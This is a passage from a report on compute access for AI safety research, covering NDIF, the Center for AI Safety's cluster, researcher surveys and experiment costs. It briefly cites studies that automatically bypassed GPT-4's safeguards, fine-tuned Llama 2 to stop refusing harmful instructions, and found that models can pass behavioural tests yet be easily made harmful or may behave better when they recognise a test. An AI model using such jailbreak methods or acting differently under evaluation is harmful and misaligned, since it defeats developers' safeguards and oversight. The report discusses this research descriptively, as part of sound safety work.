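A single edit can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the late value would then depend on itself. Formally, if an edit reads a variable v and writes to an operation a, no path through the model may lead from a to v.

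The graph also lets several people safely share one copy of a model, since their edits apply only to their own requests and never alter the stored parameters. Anthropic researchers can run any code on a model through an internal system called Garçon. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy.

### Why sharing one copy saves computing

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, slightly more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. If 20 groups wanted to study it on an ordinary supercomputer, each would have to reserve at least 11 GPUs and load its own copy, for a total of at least 220. Most of those GPUs would be idle most of the time, because an experiment can take less than a second and the researcher then spends minutes reading the result and changing the code. If each group needs the model for two minutes an hour, one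 copy can serve all 20 and still be idle for a third of the time. Zachariadis and colleagues want British centres to record this difference between occupancy and utilisation, that is, between reserving GPUs and using them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the time saved by using the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) on Meta's older OPT models, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the answer. On a machine with four H100s, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while on NDIF it was close to zero. Sending requests over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster only for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

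The gain hardly matters for small models, since Llama 3.1 8B took about six seconds to load on the same machine. NDIF is much more useful for models that a research group couldn't host.

The team also surveyed 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers studied. Of those published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. Cost and difficult engineering probably explain part of this gap, but some researchers will have chosen small models because they are easier to understand.

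### Models, money and users

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion. NDIF labels the two smaller models "hot" and the two larger ones "warm", which probably means that users have to wait while the larger ones load. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and NDIF lets users deploy other models on demand. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, so anyone who wants to study a recent open-weight model has to deploy it on demand or use another machine.

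NDIF runs on one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. The eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for either of the two largest models but not for both at once. The GPUs are part of Delta, the machine in Illinois that many NAIRR researchers also use. NCSA, which operates Delta, originally planned to support the service with the newer DeltaAI, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Because NDIF is a specialised service on general public hardware, other centres could copy it without buying a special machine.

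Northeastern University (2024) reported on 2 May 2024 that NSF had announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, lists a four-year agreement ending in 2028, with $6.2 million committed so far. NDIF gets its chips from Delta, and even renting 32 H100s for four years would cost only about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's price. So most of the grant presumably pays for engineers, user support and a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

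The service is free for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF reports more than 110 published papers, but it counts work with NDIF and NNsight together, so the total may include papers that didn't use the hosted models. The total may also miss some papers, because NDIF asks researchers to email when they publish and some won't.

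The total also doesn't show how much of the work was about safety. NDIF lists safety as one of its aims, along with understanding what models can do and how they affect society. A conference abstract titled *NDIF* recommends the service to neuroscientists, who could use artificial networks in place of brains that they can't record in full.

For open-weight models, NDIF addresses both the supply of computing power and access to models, which Reuel and colleagues treat as separate problems. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues want companies to offer the same interface for closed models, so that outsiders could send in graphs without getting the weights. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents this as a middle way between keeping a model closed and releasing it to everyone. The interface might also suit the European Commission's evaluators, who can now demand to inspect and change a model's internal state.

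### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety says its cluster has 256 A100 GPUs. Oracle hosts them in its cloud, according to the Center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Both descriptions are undated, so the size may have changed, but the Center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still featured the cluster in autumn 2026. At 40% utilisation, 256 A100s would perform about 10^24 FLOP a year, a tenth of the EU threshold. Isambard-AI could perform the same number of operations in less than six days.

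The Center for AI Safety accepts only projects on the safety of machine learning, and its staff must approve each one in advance. It refuses work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as accuracy or reasoning, even if the work also makes the model safer. The rule stops applicants from presenting ordinary AI development as safety research, but it makes it unclear whether some useful projects qualify. The *MoRFI* study of hallucination, for example, looked for ways to restore lost knowledge, which could make a model both safer and more accurate.

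Once the Center approves a project, the lead researcher can initially add up to four collaborators, and the team has no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. Access lasts for one or two periods of about four months. To extend it, the team needs a strong proposal, and staff also consider what the team has already produced on the cluster. Jobs can run for at most 48 hours, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, though staff can make exceptions to both rules.

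The hardest part of using the Center for AI Safety's cluster is getting access. According to its website, the Center limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. An undated form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, accepted no applications and stated that limited capacity had restricted the scheme mainly to professors. Trainees and early-career researchers can get more limited access. An established academic with no Schmidt grant may find it easier to get time from NAIRR.

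### What the list of papers leaves out

The Center names academics at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, among other universities, as users. Its website lists about 50 papers, describes eight of them, and links to a Google Scholar page for citations. By the definition applied to the NAIRR awards, six of the eight described papers are safety research, compared with one of the eight NAIRR projects. The Center's other two described papers are applied research on detecting Android malware and finding weaknesses in software. The Center chose which papers to describe, so the share of safety research among all its papers may be lower.

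In one of the best-known papers, researchers found an automated way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

The list doesn't show which projects failed, how many GPU-hours each one used, or whether the researchers had another machine available. The Center says the Llama 2 study had a budget of only a few hundred dollars, so it hardly depended on a free cluster. The list also includes a paper by Joey Hejna, the Stanford student who said his NAIRR project depended on NSF's GPU-hours. NSF was evidently not the only source of free computing for people he worked with. Citation counts are weak evidence for a different reason, since researchers may cite an attack often because it was easy to repeat, whether or not any developer fixed the problem.

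*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, June 2026) is an example of how hard it is to assign credit among computing services. It reports that a model can pass tests of its behaviour and still be easy to make harmful by intervening on its internals. The acknowledgements list both the Center's cluster and DeltaAI, without explaining which experiments ran where. If the Center and NSF each counted the paper as a result, adding their totals would count it twice.

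The team may not have needed both machines, since its three main models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. One of the authors, Sanmi Koyejo, also thanks Schmidt Sciences for support, so a philanthropic grant may have helped the team get machine time. If authors reported the GPU-hours they used on each machine, funders could at least split the credit according to computing time.

### Dedicated services and open calls compared

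| | NDIF | Center for AI Safety | Open-call supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first experiment | Install NNsight and register for a free key | Win approval, then log in and set up the model | Write a proposal, wait for a decision, then set up the model |
| Waiting for a run | Little for a loaded model, longer for others | A queue, worst before conference deadlines | A queue |
| Best suited to | Reading and changing activations in very large models | Fine-tuning and tests that fit within 48 hours | Long training runs on many chips |
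| Share for safety research | Most, if it includes all work on understanding models | Nearly all, by rule | Usually no reserved share |

NDIF requires by far the least effort. A competent programmer could probably finish the process in NDIF's *Get Started* in an afternoon, while a NAIRR applicant waits about six weeks or more for a decision. The Center for AI Safety's cluster saves less work, because using it is much like using a public supercomputer. According to the Center's *Getting Started*, users log in remotely, submit jobs to a scheduler and run everything themselves.

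Neither operator seems to publish average waiting times. The Center warns that users may be unable to reserve GPUs in the weeks before the deadlines of the three main machine-learning conferences. This is a disadvantage of a specialised cluster, where everyone wants GPUs at the same time. Demand should be steadier on a general machine, because climate scientists and chemists have other deadlines.

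The services also suit different parts of the same project. In the NeuronGuard study, for example, the search for safety neurons would suit NDIF, but the fine-tuning needs a private copy of the model because it would change parameters that other users share.

The Center's cluster could handle that fine-tuning easily, but larger experiments would strain it. A training run on the main model in Geodesic's inoculation study would fit within the time limit, at about 34 hours on 64 A100s, but would use a quarter of the cluster. One full run from Geodesic's earlier study of pretraining would occupy all 256 chips for ten days, and work of that size needs a machine like Isambard-AI.

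The Center reserves its entire cluster for safety research, but about 1.5% of Isambard-AI would provide the same computing power. AISI's share of Isambard-AI is unpublished. If it is larger than that, AISI controls more computing for safety research than the Center does.

### Whether dedicated services favour popular methods

A service with a narrow purpose may steer researchers towards methods that are already popular. The Center says it is "particularly excited" about work on transparency and on making language models resistant to attack. It reviews projects after each major conference deadline and considers past results when a team asks for more time. A researcher with an unusual idea that needs three years of work before the first paper would probably struggle under these rules.

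Neither operator seems to have answered this objection directly, but each has a partial reply. The Center describes its list of topics as incomplete and will consider other areas if applicants can explain how the work would improve safety. NDIF doesn't ask new users for a research proposal, so they don't need a committee to approve their ideas. NNsight works with any network written in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for AI research, and supports every experiment that researchers could write with PyTorch's own tools for intercepting activations.

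NDIF can still influence what people study by making some experiments much cheaper than others. A student can examine the activations of a trained 405-billion-parameter model for free but can't use the service to retrain it, so questions about how training produces bad behaviour may get less attention. The objection is stronger against the Center, whose staff choose the projects. But a few hundred older GPUs are unlikely to determine the direction of a field, and the big public calls also favour certain topics, which rarely include safety. The risk would be more serious if governments closed general routes to computing time and left safety researchers with only specialised services.

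## Whether a lack of computing holds safety research back

Governments and charities give away computing time because they believe researchers have good ideas they can't afford to test. In surveys, many AI researchers name other obstacles before a lack of computing, but almost nobody has asked safety researchers in particular.

### What AI researchers said in 2022

The best-known survey comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Micah Musser and four colleagues published the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reported more of the numbers. Both publications use the same answers, according to CSET's online archive of the questionnaire, *Compute Survey 2022*, so they count as one piece of evidence.

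The team listed 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from fewer than 2% of the people listed. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia.

| Question | Talent | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 52% | 51% |
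| Would you spend on it first if your budget doubled? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing, and 43% had never turned down a project because of computing. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing. A shortage of computing therefore seems to shrink projects more often than it stops them.

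CSET's main conclusion, that computing was not the primary constraint, covers all respondents, not only academics. The narrower finding about academics is that most did not name computing as a major reason they might leave for an industry job. They were, however, more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Both groups reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours, although an hour on an old chip does much less work than an hour on a new one.

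Respondents who already used the most computing worried most about running short, especially the academics among them. When asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 chose grants, 268 computing, 238 data and 148 technical staff. This fits the economists' view that researchers would rather have money than computing time.

### What has changed since

These answers describe AI research before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

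In 2022, 59% of the respondents strongly agreed that computing had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next one. That forecast now looks too low. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months.

Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on foundation models. The typical project lasted about four months, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Published figures tend to be too low. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and some had left whole experiments out. The survey is also biased because only people who had finished a paper could take part, which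 excluded anyone who gave up for lack of chips.

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academics in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The figures appear to come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024), which also found that four GPUs could train a billion-parameter model in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. Academics can therefore study how training works on a small model. But a billion parameters is tiny by today's standards, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in much larger models.

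### What publication studies add

Older publication studies treated computing as a serious source of inequality. Ahmed and Wahed argued in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) that elite universities had been crowding less prestigious ones out of top AI conferences since 2012, partly because the elite universities had more computing. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also described an advantage for elite institutions.

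A larger and more recent count is less clear-cut. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's hardware as

capacity = number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU

and used the largest set-up that the paper reported. The median rose from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is exactly the peak of four A100s.

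Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware capacity had 84 to 90% of the capacity reported each year, but only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank.

These results make it unlikely that most academics need a huge cluster to do influential work. They don't show that computing is unimportant, because only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and capacity doesn't measure how long anyone used them. The comparison also leaves out research that never became a paper.

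Publication counts are even less reliable for safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that new work often appears as preprints and blog posts. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, they had to add work from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A study limited to the big conferences would miss some of this work, including research from small groups outside universities.

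### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Researchers choose projects that fit their machines. Someone with four GPUs doesn't normally plan an experiment for 400 and then abandon it. One respondent told the CSET team, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". That person could truthfully say that a lack of computing had never stopped a project. In a publication count, the same choice would appear as a small-scale university paper, which a reader could easily take as a sign of shortage. Neither surveys nor publication counts include the experiments that nobody proposed.

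Self-selection probably also explains part of NDIF's finding that most interpretability papers studied weak models.

Gelles and colleagues warn that a general offer of free computing could widen the gap between heavy users and everyone else, because heavy users would be the most motivated to claim it. Use of America's shared research machines is consistent with this. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at universities in the top category for research activity made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

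Comparing researchers who were granted computing time with similar applicants who were rejected would avoid much of the problem. None of these studies makes that comparison, and neither NSF nor UKRI appears to have published one. Zachariadis and colleagues also asked British centres for records of why they had rejected applications, but had no more success than with the job records.

The closest available evidence compares papers rather than applicants. Another CSET respondent complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the computing to run more. Hao and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences they studied that publishes its rejections. The rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Some papers are probably rejected for this reason, but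 computing doesn't seem to decide most reviews.

### What safety researchers say

Surveys of safety researchers are small and mostly concern other questions. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists in AI reliability and security to rate areas of research, and 53 did. They rated how much success in each area would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one respondent rated at least one area highly on both.

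Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Eight other areas, including the protection of model weights and a deep understanding of how models reason, were important but too difficult for $10 million. That sum would buy 5.6 million GPU-hours at $1.80 each, so those eight areas probably lack more than chips. The ratings are rough, because some are averages from only three people.

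*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics about barriers to research with human participants, such as experiments on how people respond to a model's advice. Lack of time was the main barrier, followed by funding and then access to suitable participants. The order did not differ significantly between disciplines. Computing is unlikely to be the main cost of this kind of research.

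Neither survey was designed to measure how often a lack of computing stops a safety project. People who run safety organisations commonly complain that experienced supervisors are scarcer than money, but they are more likely to notice when they can't hire someone than when their staff don't suggest an experiment. A better survey would ask safety researchers to describe the most valuable experiment they have not run and what they would need to run it.

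### What two typical experiments cost

Without such a survey, the cost of realistic experiments is a useful guide. Suppose a team wants to study the internal activity of an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights alone need about 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each could just hold them, but the model also needs room to process text, and it is easier to divide across 16 chips. Reserving 16 chips for a 30-day month takes

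16 × 24 × 30 = 11,520 GPU-hours

which is slightly above the 10,000 GPU-hours of Britain's Gateway award. Isambard-AI's GPUs have 96 gigabytes each, so 12 of them might be enough, and a month would then take 8,640 GPU-hours and just fit.

Loading the model only for eight hours on 22 working days would bring this down to about 2,800 GPU-hours on 16 chips, and sharing a copy through a service such as NDIF would reduce it further. Changing the model takes much more hardware. Full fine-tuning by the usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software stores corrections and running averages along with the weights, so it would need at least 200 chips. Methods that need less memory train a small set of added parameters and leave the original weights unchanged.

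The second example is an experiment on how training data affect behaviour, similar to Geodesic's study of pretraining. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens requires

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 500 × 10^9 = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, that is about 15,000 H100-hours. Geodesic's slightly larger runs took about 20,000 hours each, so a real team would probably need more than the formula gives. It would also have to train at least one ordinary model for comparison.

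| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.80 an hour | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100s for a month, the hardware used for NeuronGuard | 1,440 | $2,600 | 15 days |
| A trillion-parameter model on 16 chips for a month | 11,520 | $21,000 | Does not fit |
| One training run, 7 billion parameters | 15,000 | $27,000 | 5 months |
| The same run plus an ordinary model for comparison | 30,000 | $54,000 | 10 months |

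On the four GPUs that a typical academic can use, a single training run would last longer than the typical project in Hao and colleagues' survey. On four older A100s, it would take about 16 months. But a large research grant could easily cover $54,000. Grants from AISI's Alignment Project, for example, average around £450,000. Computing is therefore a barrier for a student or lecturer without a grant, a moderate expense for a well-funded group, and almost irrelevant to someone fine-tuning small models.

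Grants are getting harder to win, which makes free computing time more valuable. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 fiscal year and that the success rate fell from 26% to 19%.

### What GPU-hours can't buy

Reuel and colleagues list access to records of how people use models as a separate problem from computing and access to the models. Different people control each of the three, so a government that provides more chips may not remove the real obstacle.

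| What a safety researcher may need | Who controls it | Would more GPU-hours help? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads them | Yes |
| Answers from a closed model | The developer | No, the researcher needs an account and credit |
| A closed model's internal activity | The developer | Only if the developer allows access |
| Records of how people use a model | The developer | Only for analysis afterwards |
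| Protection from legal action | The developer or lawmakers | No |
| Staff, supervision and free time | Employers and funders | No |

A developer could give researchers any of several kinds of access to a closed model without giving the others. A researcher with an ordinary account can send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The researcher would also want to examine the model's internal activity to find out whether it recognises a test and behaves better because of it. The researcher would need usage records, which contain private conversations, to learn how often real users receive harmful advice.

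Developers give academics some access. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined six programmes run by AI companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit for researchers, and notes that Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Seats and credit pay for ordinary use, which can remove the cost of a large behavioural test, but they don't by themselves let anyone examine a model's internals.

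Legal protection matters because safety testers often have to break a developer's terms of use. A researcher looking for jailbreaks has to try to make the model misbehave, and the company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. The EU's Code of Practice gives evaluators some protection from this, but California's SB 53 gives outside testers none. Access to a public supercomputer does not help if a university's lawyers have advised a researcher against the study.

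Applications also take up researchers' time, especially at universities with few administrators. Allen and Taufer describe academics who must act as budget planners, project managers and compliance officers for their own grants. Free access to a machine can save some of this work if the application form is short, but adds to it if researchers must write a long proposal and several reports.

### From an award to permitted use

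A researcher who wins access may still be unable to use it because their university has not permitted the intended work. Lavinda calls this the "authorization gap". The study considered 15 schemes on 19 September 2026 and included ten that offered models or AI computing to academics, one of which was the NAIRR pilot.

Lavinda found only three hidden conditions for access across all ten schemes, fewer than expected, and nine of the ten stated who was eligible. The gaps came later in the process. Six schemes did not state how long access would last, and seven did not report whether people used their awards or what resulted. In eight or nine, the public terms did not clearly show that researchers could use an award without further action by the university. That count includes unclear cases, so researchers in some of those schemes may not have faced a barrier.

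The study also describes one case at an unnamed American university. A company had awarded a research group a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so the lead researcher asked for permission to use the workspace with public scientific data and was issued a ticket. Eighteen days later, the university had neither made a decision nor requested documents, and it still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the paper.

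This is one case, and Lavinda was the researcher who had won the award. The counts come from two AI-assisted readings of the documents. On whether a clear path existed, the readings agreed for only five of the ten schemes. The study also isn't specific to safety research, but it identifies a plausible cause of wasted awards that a programme wouldn't notice by counting the awards it made. If a three-month award starts running on the day it is made, an 18-day delay uses up a fifth of it.

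Safety projects could easily face longer delays, because a university may hesitate over a study that asks a model for help with a cyberattack, even when the purpose is to prevent one. Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many awards are ever used, how long it takes for use to begin, whether the university has cleared the work, and whether the project is still active after a fixed period such as 90 days. These figures would cost little to collect and would show funders whether to spend more on chips or on someone who can get a project approved.

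### What open-weight models allow

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. Researchers who have downloaded the weights can inspect the activations, switch off parts of the network, retrain it or attack it without asking the developer. They can also repeat a test years later on the same model, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed one at any time. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in research on foundation models.

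Results from open-weight models sometimes carry over to closed ones. In one project on the Center for AI Safety's list, researchers developed an automated attack on the safeguards of open-weight models, then used it to bypass GPT-4's. They needed the open weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would weaken the model's refusals most.

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the leading closed ones. This delay hardly matters to a study of why fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour, because the mechanism is probably similar in both. It matters a great deal when researchers want to know whether any model can yet carry out a certain kind of attack, because companies have already released more capable systems by the time researchers can test the open-weight ones. An outsider who finds a dangerous ability in a new open-weight model is also too late to prevent its release.

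Open weights reveal little about the rest of a commercial product. A company may also use filters, hidden instructions and staff who monitor suspicious accounts, and outsiders can't reproduce these from a download. The weights also don't show what happened inside the company during training. Findings don't always transfer even between open models, as Geodesic's inoculation study showed. Researchers have to test a closed model to draw conclusions about it.

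### Does public computing speed up capabilities too?

A more basic objection is that free computing may advance AI's capabilities at least as much as its safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that researchers need a lot of computing to check whether a promising idea works at large scale. If public machines supply that computing, companies can adopt the ideas that succeed. The same paper notes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing limits frontier research, so the size of this effect is unknown.

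Safety research can also improve capabilities directly. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell. A committee that approves only safety projects can't rule out such side effects.

One reply is that public awards to universities are too small to be likely to produce a frontier model. Even the largest award in Britain's 2026 call is far below the American threshold, and companies already train models above it. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. A good idea from a small experiment could still contribute to a frontier model.

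The balance between capability and safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The paper assumes these shares for a scenario and doesn't discuss public awards, but the shares allow a rough calculation. If a government adds computing equal to 1% of the company's total and divides it equally between the two kinds of research, capability research has 1% more computing and safety research has 10% more.

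If s is the share of the public hours that goes to safety, safety research grows proportionally faster when

s / 5 > (1 − s) / 50

which holds when s is above 1/11, or about 9%. In practice the bar is lower, because much public computing goes to work on fusion, lakes or cancer that does little for either side. The calculation treats an hour of computing as equally useful wherever it goes, and it ignores safety work that also improves capabilities. Gan's model shows why that omission matters. Committing a fixed share of computing to safety before anyone knows how well safety research works costs little in most of the cases tested, but it can cost much more if the safety work also advances capabilities.

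Governments can influence the balance through how they award machine time. They could reserve a share for safety, ask applicants how their results might improve capabilities, and turn down projects that seem mainly to do so. The Center for AI Safety already turns down such projects. NAIRR's first call showed that a broad safety theme is not enough to direct awards.

Strict rules would exclude some useful safety work, and applicants would learn to describe ordinary AI development as safety research. The objection is most serious for schemes such as Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which supports companies that aim to build and sell better AI products.
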